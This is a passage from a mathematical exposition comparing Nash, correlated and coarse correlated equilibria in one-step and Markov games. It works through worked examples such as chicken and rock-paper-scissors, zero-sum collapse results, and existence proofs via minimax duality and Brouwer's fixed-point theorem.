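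For one-step games, *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) represents a deviation as a table with one row per recommendation, where each row lists the probabilities of the actions that the player takes instead. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by using any such table. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, this only has to hold for tables whose rows are all the same, because a player who opts out before hearing the recommendation can't respond to it. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

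Learning an equilibrium is also harder when it must lie in a smaller set. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Jin and colleagues need about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ training episodes to find an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium and $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ to find a correlated one, where $A$ is the largest number of actions of any player. With ten actions, the correlated equilibrium therefore takes ten times as many episodes. They give no similar guarantee for Nash equilibria of general-sum games, which are PPAD-hard to find.

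### The two proofs

Jin and colleagues prove both inclusions for approximate equilibria, and the same ε holds throughout.

**Nash implies correlated.** Let $\pi$ be an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium and $\phi_i$ any strategy modification for player $i$. Because $\pi$ is a product policy, player $i$'s recommendations depend on a private signal $\omega_i$ that is independent of everyone else's. The modified policy $\phi_i\diamond\pi_i$ uses only $\omega_i$ and the history, so player $i$ could have chosen it as an ordinary independent policy. A best response does at least as well:

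$$V_{i,1}^{(\phi_i\diamond\pi_i)\times\pi_{-i}}(s_1)\ \le\ V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1)\ \le\ V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1)+\varepsilon .$$

This holds for every $\phi_i$, so $\pi$ is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium. *Correlated optimin* (2026) explains this for one-step games in terms of beliefs. Hearing a recommendation does not change the probabilities the player assigns to the others' actions, and the recommended action was already a best response to those probabilities.

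**Correlated implies coarse.** Let $\pi$ be an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium. Player $i$ has a deterministic best response $\pi_i'$, which is a function of the history alone. Let $\phi_i$ be the modification that returns the action of $\pi_i'$ whatever the recommendation was. A player who uses it plays exactly $\pi_i'$, so

$$V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1)\ =\ V_{i,1}^{\phi_i\diamond\pi}(s_1)\ \le\ V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1)+\varepsilon ,$$

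which is the coarse condition.

Together the proofs show that a policy's correlated gap is never smaller than its coarse gap, and that the two are equal for product policies. The second proof needs modifications that can depend on the history, because $\pi_i'$ may depend on it, so the chain of inclusions can fail for non-Markov policies if modifications must be memoryless. The first proof also works for a player who sees their whole plan in advance, since under a product policy the plan gives no information about the other players. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore an NFCE, and the NFCE set lies between the Nash and correlated sets.

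### Mixing the two tests breaks the chain

For Markov policies, both proofs work from any step and state. The inclusions therefore hold if all three notions use the same test, whether start-only or every-state. They can fail if Nash equilibrium uses the start-only test and the other two use the every-state test.

For example, the mismatch policy from the entry game, in which player 1 stops and the plan at $b$ is (B,S), is an exact Nash equilibrium from the start, but it is not even a coarse correlated equilibrium under the every-state test.

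For general-sum games, Liu and colleagues define only an approximate Nash equilibrium, and its condition applies only at the initial state. Their exact correlated and coarse correlated equilibria must satisfy their conditions at every state. They then state the usual chain of inclusions. If we set ε = 0 in their definition to get exact Nash equilibrium, the chain is false as written, and the mismatch policy is a counterexample. The inclusions would still hold if the Nash condition applied at every state and the other two only at the initial state, because a policy that satisfies a condition at every state also satisfies it at the initial state.

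### Correlated but not Nash

One-step games are Markov games, so a one-step example is enough to show that an inclusion is strict. Aumann's device for the game of chicken is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. It recommends (Top, Left), (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left) with probability 1/3 each, so player 1 plays Bottom a third of the time and player 2 plays Right a third of the time. If they randomized independently at these rates, they would play (Bottom, Right) with probability 1/9. The device never recommends that pair, so its distribution is not a product policy.

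The mixed Nash equilibrium has exactly the same marginal probabilities. Each player chooses the cautious action, Top or Left, with probability 2/3:

| | Top, Left (6,6) | Top, Right (2,7) | Bottom, Left (7,2) | Bottom, Right (0,0) | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed Nash** | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 14/3 |
| **Aumann's device** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |

The device moves probability 1/9 from the crash at (0,0) and another 1/9 from (6,6) to the two outcomes in which one player yields. This raises the players' combined payoff by 2/3. Each player's own action probabilities are the same under both policies.

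The full set of correlated equilibria is easy to work out here. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the probabilities of the four outcomes, in the order of the table. Player 1 obeys Top if $6a+2b\ge 7a$, which means $2b\ge a$, and obeys Bottom if $7c\ge 6c+2d$, which means $c\ge 2d$. Player 2's conditions are $2c\ge a$ and $b\ge 2d$. The distributions that satisfy all four form a solid with five corners:

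| Corner $(a,b,c,d)$ | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2, 7 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 7, 2 | Yes |
| (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9) | 14/3, 14/3 | Yes |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) | 21/4, 21/4 | No |
| (0, 2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 18/5, 18/5 | No |

Calvó-Armengol, in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, finds that the set of correlated equilibria has five corners in every two-player, two-action game of coordination or anticoordination. Chicken is an anticoordination game, because each player's best reply is to do the opposite of the other. Lotteries over its three Nash equilibria form only a flat triangle inside the three-dimensional set of correlated equilibria.

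The best corner gives each player 21/4, more than Aumann's device. The worst symmetric one gives each player 18/5, less than either gets in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The larger set of equilibria includes worse outcomes as well as better ones, so correlation helps only if someone chooses the device well.

### Coarse but not correlated

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three actions uniformly at random and recommends it to both players. They always tie, so each gets 0. A player who opts out in advance faces an opponent who is equally likely to play each action, and so also gets 0 on average. Neither player gains by opting out, so the policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

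A player who can respond to the recommendation wins every time. On hearing "rock", the player knows that the opponent also heard "rock", and plays paper. The other two recommendations work the same way. The correlated gap is therefore 1, the most that any deviation in this game could gain from a tie.

The difference can also matter for how much the players earn. Neely (2013), in *A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games*, gives this example, with new names here for the actions:

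| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 50 | 5, 1 |
| **Middle** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |

The game has one correlated equilibrium, which is also its only Nash equilibrium, with payoffs of 3.5 for player 1 and 2.4 for player 2. Player 2 would prefer (Top, Left), but player 1 would respond to Left with Middle. In one coarse correlated equilibrium, the mediator still chooses (Top, Left) with probability 0.15, along with (Middle, Left) with probability 0.60, (Middle, Right) with 0.15 and (Bottom, Right) with 0.10. Player 1 still gets 3.5, but player 2 gets 9.3.

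If player 1 opts out before hearing a recommendation, player 2 plays Left three quarters of the time. Always playing Middle or always playing Bottom then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3.5, so player 1 gains nothing by opting out. But if player 1 hears "Top", switching to Middle raises the expected payoff from 2 to 4. Player 1 hears "Top" with probability 0.15, so the correlated gap is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3.

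Neely concludes that all players benefit if those who opt out don't hear the mediator's suggestions. This is true in his example, where every coarse correlated equilibrium gives both players at least as high a payoff as the Nash equilibrium. In general, the inclusion implies only that the mediator has more policies to choose from, and that the best of them, by any given standard, is at least as good as the best in the smaller set. Finding the best one can be hard when play has several steps. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games*, extend the coarse notion to sequential games and look for an optimal equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff. They find it in polynomial time for two-player games without chance moves, and prove that the problem is NP-hard with chance moves or more players.

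### With two actions each, the last two notions agree

In both examples, at least one player has three actions, because in a one-step game where each player has two actions, every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

To prove this, take a player with actions x and y. Let $g_y$ be the expected gain from playing y when told x and obeying otherwise, and let $g_x$ be the gain from playing x when told y and obeying otherwise. Both are averages over all recommendations. There are only four modifications:

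| Modification | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Obey | 0 |
| Always play x | $g_x$ |
| Always play y | $g_y$ |
| Do the opposite | $g_x+g_y$ |

A player who always plays y departs from the recommendation only when it is x, so the gain is $g_y$. The coarse condition requires $g_x\le 0$ and $g_y\le 0$. The gain from swapping the two actions is $g_x+g_y$, which is then also at most zero, so no modification increases the player's payoff.

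The proof doesn't depend on the number of players or on any symmetry in the payoffs. In a University of Frankfurt problem set, students prove the result for symmetric two-player games and then determine whether it extends to asymmetric ones, which it does. Because of this result, *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) can define correlated equilibrium using only fixed replacement actions. In a game with more actions, that definition would describe coarse correlated equilibrium.

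For approximate equilibria, the correlated gap can be twice the coarse gap. If $g_x$ and $g_y$ are both at most ε, doing the opposite of each recommendation gains at most 2ε. This bound is reached when player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2 and 0 otherwise, player 2 always gets 0, and the mediator recommends (x,y) or (y,x) with equal probability. Player 1 never matches by obeying, matches half the time by always playing x or always playing y, and always matches by doing the opposite. The coarse gap is therefore 1/2 and the correlated gap is 1.

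A third action can separate the notions even if it is only a copy of one the player already has. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, uses an example of this kind. Player 1 gets 1 for playing Top against Left or Bottom against Right, and 0 otherwise, while player 2 always gets 0. Suppose the mediator always recommends Top and has player 2 play Left or Right with equal probability. Player 1 gets 1/2 either way, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Now add an action Top′ with the same payoffs as Top, and let the mediator choose:

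| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| **Top′** | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 |

Player 1's payoff is still 1/2, and no fixed action gives more, so the policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But when Top′ is recommended, player 1 now knows that player 2 will play Right. Player 1 gains 1/3 on average by playing Bottom whenever Top′ is recommended.

Brandl uses this difference to characterise the two notions. His axioms for correlated equilibrium allow the mediator to split an action's probability between copies of the action only if each copy carries the same information about the other players. His axioms for coarse correlated equilibrium allow any split, but have a weaker rationality requirement. Players need only choose a dominant action when one exists, whereas correlated equilibrium never recommends an action that another action strictly dominates.

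The two-action result does not extend to games with several steps. In the matching-and-bonus game of the previous section, each player has at most two actions at a time, yet the policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. Across the steps, a player has more than two combinations of actions to choose from.

### Mixing equilibria

In a one-step game, the conditions for correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium are finitely many linear inequalities in the probabilities $p(\boldsymbol a)$. If two distributions satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the two, so both sets are convex. Nash equilibria must also satisfy the product condition, which is not linear. At state $b$ of the entry game, (B,B) and (S,S) are both Nash equilibria, but a fair coin toss between them is not, because the players' choices are not independent.

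Brandl treats convexity as a requirement on any reasonable notion of equilibrium that allows correlation. He argues that if each of two devices is acceptable, uncertainty about which one is in use should not make the result unacceptable. Nash equilibrium does not meet this requirement.

There are two ways to average policies in a Markov game, but only one is guaranteed to preserve a bound on the gain from deviating. In that one, a single toss of a shared coin before play begins chooses a whole policy. Suppose that the players follow $\pi$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi'$ otherwise, and that no permitted deviation gains more than ε against either policy. Any deviation from the mixture gains $\lambda$ times what it gains against $\pi$, plus $1-\lambda$ times what it gains against $\pi'$, which is at most ε. The bound holds even if the players see the coin and can prepare a different deviation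 for each outcome, because each of those deviations gains at most ε. The mixture is a valid policy under Jin and colleagues' definition because the shared signal ω can include the coin toss.

The other way is to average the probabilities separately in each state. This keeps the policy Markov, but it can destroy a correlated equilibrium. Take two Nash equilibria of the entry game:

- In "Enter, (B,B)", player 1 enters and both players choose B. Player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1.
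- In "Stop, (S,S)", player 1 stops and both would choose S at $b$. Player 1 gets 5/4, and entering would give only 1.

Averaging them state by state has player 1 enter with probability 1/2 and has the players toss a new shared coin at $b$. Entering is then worth 3/2, and player 1's expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac54+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32=\tfrac{11}{8}.$$

Player 1 can get 3/2 by entering every time and following the coin at $b$, so the correlated gap is 1/8. Stopping made sense when entry led to (S,S) and a payoff of 1, but averaging raised the value of $b$ to 3/2 and left the instruction to stop unchanged.

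The averaged policy is still a coarse correlated equilibrium. If player 1 ignores all signals, their best payoff is 5/4, which they get by stopping. Player 2 gets 3/4 by following the policy and at most 1/2 by ignoring the coin.

Suppose that a single coin toss chooses between the two equilibria before play. On heads the players follow "Enter, (B,B)", and on tails they follow "Stop, (S,S)". Player 1's expected payoff is $\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac54=\tfrac{13}{8}$. If player 1 is told "Stop", she knows that player 2 would respond to entry with S, so entering would give her at most 1, while stopping gives her $\tfrac54$. Following the recommendation is therefore best, and the policy is a correlated equilibrium.

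Player 2's response after tails matters even though play never reaches it. A Markov policy can produce the same visible behaviour, with player 1 entering half the time and both players always choosing B at $b$. But player 1 could then gain 3/8 by entering every time, for a payoff of 2. The single coin prevents this by linking the instruction to stop with what player 2 would do at $b$, which a Markov policy cannot do.

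### What collapses in two-player zero-sum games

The three notions are much closer in two-player zero-sum games. If σ is an ε-approximate Markov coarse correlated equilibrium and each player draws their own action independently, with the same probabilities as under σ, the resulting product policy $\pi^\sigma$ is a 2ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. Kalogiannis and Panageas prove this in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, and MacQueen (2023) treats one-step games in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*.

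A short proof adds up the two players' gains:

1. Recall that, with two players, a best response earns the same against σ as against $\pi^\sigma$. The best-response values $V_1^\dagger$ and $V_2^\dagger$ are therefore the same in both cases.
2. The two players' values sum to zero under σ and also under $\pi^\sigma$. Subtracting either pair from the best-response values thus gives the same total:

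$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(V_i^{\dagger}-V_i^{\pi^\sigma}\big)\ =\ \sum_{i=1}^{2}V_i^{\dagger}\ =\ \sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(V_i^{\dagger}-V_i^{\sigma}\big)\ \le\ 2\varepsilon .$$

3. Under a product policy, neither player's gain can be negative, since keeping one's own policy is one of the options. Each gain is therefore at most 2ε.

The factor of two is the best possible. Let player 1's payoffs be 3 and 1 in the top row and −3 and −1 in the bottom row, and let the mediator pick (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Right) with equal probability. Player 1 gets 1 on average and could get 2 by always playing Top. Player 2 loses 1 on average and could lose 0 by always playing either column, so the coarse gap is 1. If the players instead draw their actions independently with the same probabilities, player 1 gets 0 on average and could still get 2 by always playing Top, so the Nash gap is 2.

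If σ is not Markov, the proof still works for two players. Each player uses a private copy of the signal ω instead of the shared one, and a deviator who ignores the signal faces the same distribution of opponent play as before.

The result is useful in learning. MacQueen points out that when players use learning rules with vanishing regret, so that no fixed action would have earned them noticeably more on average, their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's own average play therefore approaches a Nash equilibrium.

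The three sets can differ even in two-player zero-sum games. Liu and colleagues write that the three notions "coincide" in these games, a common phrase that is wrong if it means that the sets are equal. The rock-paper-scissors policy in which both players always match is a coarse correlated equilibrium but neither a correlated nor a Nash equilibrium. If every payoff is zero, any joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium, including a shared coin toss, which is not a Nash equilibrium because it is not a product policy.

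In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff in all three kinds of exact equilibrium is the value of the game to that player. The marginals of any exact equilibrium also form a Nash equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each player's marginal is uniformly random, which gives the game's only Nash equilibrium. To find a Nash equilibrium, it is therefore enough to compute a coarse correlated equilibrium and have each player sample independently from their own marginal.

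In general-sum games, the marginals of a correlated equilibrium may not form a Nash equilibrium. In the entry game, the shared coin at $b$ has each player choose B half the time. Against an independent opponent who does so, player 1 gets 1 from B and 1/2 from S, and so would always choose B. Chicken's device is an exception, since its marginals happen to be those of the mixed Nash equilibrium.

### More than two players

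With three or more players, zero-sum rewards are not enough. Any general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who takes no actions and pays for everyone else's rewards. Kalogiannis and Panageas show that the collapse survives under two conditions:

- In every state, each player's reward is a sum of two-player interactions, and all the players' rewards add up to zero.
- In every state, a single player's action determines the probabilities of the next state. Different states may have different controllers.

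If σ is an ε-approximate Markov coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game with $n$ players, its marginals form an $n\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof that adds up the gains also works for $n$ players. Because rewards are sums of pairwise terms, a deviator's expected reward depends on each opponent's separate probabilities and not on how the opponents coordinate. Because one player controls the transitions in each state, the transitions don't depend on that coordination either. The best-response values are therefore the same under σ and under its marginals, which is all that step 1 requires. Since coarse correlated equilibria of finite-horizon games are feasible to compute, this gives an algorithm for approximate Nash equilibria in these games that runs in time polynomial in the number of players, states, steps and actions and in $1/\varepsilon$.

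Kalogiannis and Panageas also construct a three-player game to show that the condition on transitions matters. A smaller game with the same rewards shows why. At step 1, players 1 and 2 each choose to take or to wait, and taking gives a reward of 1/20. If both take, play moves to a state where each of them loses 1/2. Otherwise play ends. Player 3 has no choices and receives the negative of the other two players' total reward. Suppose a shared coin flip decides which of the two players takes.

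Players 1 and 2 each get 1/40 on average. A player who always waits gets 0, and one who always takes gets $\tfrac1{20}-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=-\tfrac15$, so the policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If the two players toss private coins, both take a quarter of the time, and each gets $\tfrac1{40}-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=-\tfrac1{10}$. Either could gain 1/10 by always waiting, so the marginals are not a Nash equilibrium. The proof fails for player 3, whose payoff depends on how often players 1 and 2 take together. It changes from −1/20 to 1/5 although the other players' separate probabilities stay the same.

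The marginals of a coarse correlated equilibrium may also fail to form a Nash equilibrium when one player controls all transitions but the rewards are not zero-sum. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) constructs an example. In one state, each player chooses action 1 with probability 1/5, and the player who does not control the transitions wants to match the controller. If the players draw their actions independently, they match with probability 17/25. The non-controlling player would match with probability 4/5 by always choosing action 0, so the marginals are not a Nash equilibrium.

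Park and colleagues relax the condition on transitions. In their games, the controller may be chosen at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, and that player's action then determines the probabilities of the next state. In one example, a security game, a group of attackers chooses which internet addresses to attack, and each user chooses an address to use. The attackers gain what the users lose, and the users' choices gradually raise the security level of the addresses they pick. The rewards are pairwise because the users interact only with the attackers.

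For games with horizon $H$, Park and colleagues bound the Nash gap of the marginals by $(n+1)H\varepsilon$ at every state. Summing the players' gains improves this to $n\varepsilon$, because the transition probabilities still depend on each player's marginal separately when the controller is chosen by lottery. Both arguments need σ to be Markov. If a hidden signal links several steps, one opponent's earlier action can reveal what another will do later, and the marginals in each state omit that information.

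## Why every finite one-step game has all three equilibria

The stage games of a Markov game are one-step games with finitely many players and actions. If every such game has an equilibrium of a given kind, we can choose one in each stage game, working backward from the last step, and combine the choices into a policy that is an equilibrium of the same kind for the whole game.

Nash proved in 1951 that every finite one-step game has a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium, so those exist too. Nash's proof relies on a fixed-point theorem from topology, but the existence of the two looser kinds can be proved without one. Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989) uses only linear duality to prove that correlated equilibria exist. Farina's *Computation of exact equilibria* (2024) simplifies their argument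 for the coarse case, which is the easiest place to start.

### A contest over fixed actions

In a contest between a mediator and a challenger, the mediator picks a probability distribution $\mu$ over joint actions. The challenger names a player $i$ and a fixed action $b$, and scores player $i$'s expected gain from always playing $b$ instead of following $\mu$. The distribution $\mu$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no choice of $i$ and $b$ gives the challenger a positive score.

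The challenger may also randomise, naming the pair $(i,b)$ with probability $\nu(i,b)$. Against a known $\mu$ this doesn't help, because an average of scores cannot exceed the highest of them. The expected score is

$$G(\mu,\nu)=\sum_{i,b}\nu(i,b)\;\mathbb E_{\boldsymbol a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(\boldsymbol a)\big].$$

Each side has finitely many options and $G$ is linear in both distributions, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies:

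$$\min_\mu\max_\nu G(\mu,\nu)=\max_\nu\min_\mu G(\mu,\nu).$$

The mediator commits first on the left, and the challenger commits first on the right. By the theorem, the score is the same in either order. Farina describes the theorem as a direct consequence of linear programming duality, the fact that a solvable linear optimisation problem has a partner problem with the same optimal value.

We want to show that the left side is at most zero, since some single $\mu$ then withstands every deviation. The right side is easier to bound, because there the mediator already knows $\nu$ and can choose $\mu$ to suit it. Let $w_i=\sum_b\nu(i,b)$ be the total weight on player $i$. The mediator has the players act independently, with player $i$ choosing $b$ with probability

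$$x_i(b)=\frac{\nu(i,b)}{w_i}.$$

If $w_i=0$, player $i$ can do anything. The challenger's part of the score from player $i$ is then

$$\sum_b\nu(i,b)\big[u_i(b,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big]=w_i\Big[\sum_b x_i(b)\,u_i(b,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\Big]=0 .$$

The bracket is zero because the challenger replaces player $i$'s action with a random draw from the distribution player $i$ was already using. The players act independently, so the replacement makes no difference on average.

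For any $\nu$, the mediator can therefore choose a $\mu$ that keeps the score at most zero. The right side of the minimax equation is then at most zero, so the left side is too, and any $\mu$ that attains the minimum there is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The product distribution $x$ is usually not that equilibrium, because the mediator built it for one particular $\nu$. In chicken, suppose the challenger puts all the weight on "player 1 always plays Top". The mediator can respond with (Top, Left), which gives the challenger a payoff of 0, but player 2 could gain 1 by moving to Right. A distribution that works against every $\nu$ is in general an average of many products, and the averaging introduces correlation.

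### A contest over switches

For correlated equilibrium, the challenger now names a player $i$ and two actions $a$ and $b$. If the mediator recommends $a$ to player $i$, the challenger's score is player $i$'s gain from playing $b$ instead, and otherwise the score is zero. Aumann showed that it is enough to consider these single switches.

By Neely's count, a coarse correlated equilibrium must satisfy one condition for each action of each player, while a correlated equilibrium must satisfy $|\mathcal A_i|(|\mathcal A_i|-1)$ conditions for each player $i$. With two players and ten actions each, that is 20 conditions for the coarse notion and 180 for the correlated one.

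Let $y_i(a,b)$ be the weight that the challenger puts on switching player $i$ from $a$ to $b$. The mediator again answers with independent play, but now needs probabilities that satisfy a balance condition for every action $a$:

$$x_i(a)\sum_{b}y_i(a,b)=\sum_{c}x_i(c)\,y_i(c,a).$$

The left side is the probability that the switches move away from $a$, and the right side is the probability that they move onto $a$. To see why balance is enough, fix the others' actions $a_{-i}$ and collect the terms that contain each payoff of player $i$. The challenger's score from player $i$ is

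$$\sum_{a,b}x_i(a)\,y_i(a,b)\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a,a_{-i})\big]=\sum_a u_i(a,a_{-i})\Big[\sum_c x_i(c)\,y_i(c,a)-x_i(a)\sum_b y_i(a,b)\Big].$$

Every bracket on the right is zero, whatever the payoffs and whatever the other players do. In von Stengel's slides, *Correlated Equilibria*, the weights $y_i$ are a "deviation plan", and the balanced probabilities cancel its effect.

Balanced probabilities always exist. If we scale the weights so that the total probability of leaving each action is less than 1, they define a Markov chain, a random process that jumps from action to action with fixed probabilities. A balanced $x_i$ is a stationary distribution of this chain, meaning that a jump leaves it unchanged. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, find one by starting from any distribution, shifting probability between actions according to the weights, and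 repeating until the flows cancel.

The minimax theorem also gives it, so the proof doesn't need Markov chain theory. We drop the subscript $i$ and, for any distribution $\pi$ over the player's actions, write $N(\pi,t)$ for the outflow from action $t$ minus the inflow.

1. An opponent picks $t$ with probability $\tau(t)$ and wants the net outflow to be low. Summing over the opponent's choices gives $\sum_t\tau(t)N(\pi,t)=\sum_{s,b}\pi(s)\,y(s,b)\,[\tau(s)-\tau(b)]$.
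2. If $\tau$ is known, put all of $\pi$ on the action where $\tau$ is largest. No term is then negative.
3. By the minimax theorem, some single $\pi$ has $N(\pi,t)\ge0$ for every $t$.
4. Whatever leaves one action arrives at another, so the numbers $N(\pi,t)$ sum to zero. Since none is negative, all of them are zero.

The rest of the proof follows the coarse case. For any weights on the switches, some distribution over joint actions makes the weighted expected gain zero. By the minimax theorem, there is then a single distribution under which no switch has a positive expected gain, and that distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

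With two actions per player, balance and the coarse proof give the same rule: play each action in proportion to the weight on switching to it. With three actions they can differ. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the challenger puts weight 1/2 on switching player 1 from rock to paper, 1/4 on paper to scissors and 1/4 on scissors to rock. Balance requires player 1 to play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. Playing in proportion to the weight on each target would instead give 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the challenger would then score 1/8 whenever player 2 plays paper.

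### The contest in chicken

Take the game of chicken from the previous section, and suppose that the challenger announces these weights:

- 0.4 on player 1 switching from Top to Bottom, and 0.2 on the reverse.
- 0.1 on player 2 switching from Left to Right, and 0.3 on the reverse.

Balance for player 1 requires $0.4\,x_1(\text{Top})=0.2\,x_1(\text{Bottom})$, so player 1 plays Top with probability 1/3. For player 2, $0.1\,x_2(\text{Left})=0.3\,x_2(\text{Right})$ gives Left with probability 3/4. The challenger's weighted scores are:

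| Joint action | Probability | Score from player 1 | Score from player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top, Left** | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Top, Right** | 1/12 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| **Bottom, Left** | 1/2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| **Bottom, Right** | 1/6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The probability-weighted average of each score column is zero. Because the average total is zero, at least one joint action must have a total of zero or less, and here two do. The mediator could therefore also answer these weights with (Top, Right) alone.

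If the mediator had to announce the product distribution first, the challenger would do better by putting all the weight on the switch from Right to Left, which gains player 2 an average of 1/4. With Aumann's device for chicken, however, each of the four switches loses 1/3 on average, so the challenger gets −1/3 whatever the weights.

### Betting against the players

Nau and McCardle found their proof independently of Hart and Schmeidler's somewhat earlier one, using the theory of betting. They replace the challenger with an outside observer. A player who chooses one action over another shows that they would trade the other action's payoff for the chosen action's payoff. The observer accepts such trades in any amounts, and the players should avoid any outcome at which the observer can win money from the group without risking a loss at some other outcome. The remaining outcomes are called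 "jointly coherent".

One of their examples has these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Suppose the observer takes two units of the bet on player 1's choice of Bottom over Top and one unit of the bet on player 2's choice of Right over Left. The observer wins 2 at (Bottom, Left), 1 at (Top, Right) and 1 at (Bottom, Right), and breaks even at (Top, Left), which is the only jointly coherent outcome.

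If no outcome of a game were coherent, the observer could combine bets to win at every outcome. But the players could then use the balanced probabilities, under which the observer wins nothing on average. This is a contradiction, so at least one outcome must be coherent. Informally, there must be an outcome at which no player should have done otherwise.

Nau and McCardle then use duality to prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability, which is a stronger result than existence. In the example, it implies that the only correlated equilibrium puts probability 1 on (Top, Left). In chicken, all four outcomes are jointly coherent because the mixed Nash equilibrium gives each of them positive probability.

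### Nash's fixed point

The contest can't produce a Nash equilibrium in general. The mediator's answers were all product distributions, but the minimax theorem requires the mediator to choose from a convex set, and the set of product distributions is not convex. Independent play can also be described by listing each player's own probabilities, and these lists do form a convex set. But payoffs multiply the players' probabilities together, so the score is no longer linear in the mediator's choice.

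Nash works with these lists. Let $x$ be a profile, one probability distribution for each player, and let

$$\varphi_i(b)=\max\big(0,\ u_i(b,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big)$$

be the amount by which action $b$ beats player $i$'s current average payoff, or zero if it doesn't. Nash's map replaces $x_i$ with

$$x_i'(b)=\frac{x_i(b)+\varphi_i(b)}{1+\sum_c\varphi_i(c)} .$$

The numerator adds weight to actions that do better than average, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one again. The map from $x$ to $x'$ is continuous. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point in place, so some profile satisfies $x'=x$.

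It remains to show that this profile is an equilibrium.

1. Among the actions that player $i$ uses with positive probability, at least one earns no more than player $i$'s average payoff, because an average cannot be lower than everything that goes into it. Call this action $b$, so $\varphi_i(b)=0$.
2. The new probability of $b$ is therefore $x_i(b)$ divided by $1+\sum_c\varphi_i(c)$.
3. The map leaves $x_i(b)$ unchanged, so the divisor must be 1, and $\varphi_i(c)=0$ for every action $c$.
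4. No action earns player $i$ more than the current average. The same holds for every player, so $x$ is a Nash equilibrium.

Conversely, in a Nash equilibrium every $\varphi_i(c)$ is zero, so the map does not move it. The fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

In chicken, let both players start by choosing the cautious action, Top or Left, with probability 1/2. The cautious action earns 4 and the other earns 3.5, so the average is 3.75. The cautious action exceeds the average by 0.25, so its new probability is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. Applying the map again gives about 0.63. At 2/3 both actions earn 14/3, so the map leaves the probabilities unchanged, and this is the mixed equilibrium. The other two fixed points are the equilibria in which one player always chooses the cautious action and the other never does.

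Applying the map repeatedly doesn't always lead to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the only equilibrium has both players choose heads half the time. Near this equilibrium, each application of the map multiplies the distance to it by about $\sqrt2$. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no practical way to find it.

Nash's earlier published proof used Kakutani's theorem, which covers maps that assign a set of points to each point. He called the version based on Brouwer's theorem "a considerable improvement". The map in that version also shows that a game with interchangeable players has an equilibrium in which all of them use the same probabilities. It sends every profile in which the players use the same probabilities to a profile of the same kind, and these profiles form a convex set, so Brouwer's theorem applies within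 that set.

Nash's proof and the proof for correlated equilibrium both use probabilities that stay the same when weight moves between actions. Nau and McCardle point out that in their proof the challenger fixes the rates of movement in advance, so the map is linear and the fixed point is just a stationary distribution, whereas in Nash's the rates depend on the profile itself.

### Why linear methods stop short of Nash

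A different proof could not remove this difference entirely, because linear programming cannot compute some Nash equilibria of games with three or more players. The correlated equilibria of a game form a polytope defined by linear inequalities with the payoffs as coefficients. Farina notes that if the payoffs are rational, the corners of this polytope are rational too, and the same is true of coarse correlated equilibria.

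Nash's own example of his theory is a simplified three-player poker game with whole-number stakes and a single equilibrium. In it, the first player bets on a high card with probability

$$\frac{21-\sqrt{321}}{10}\approx 0.308 .$$

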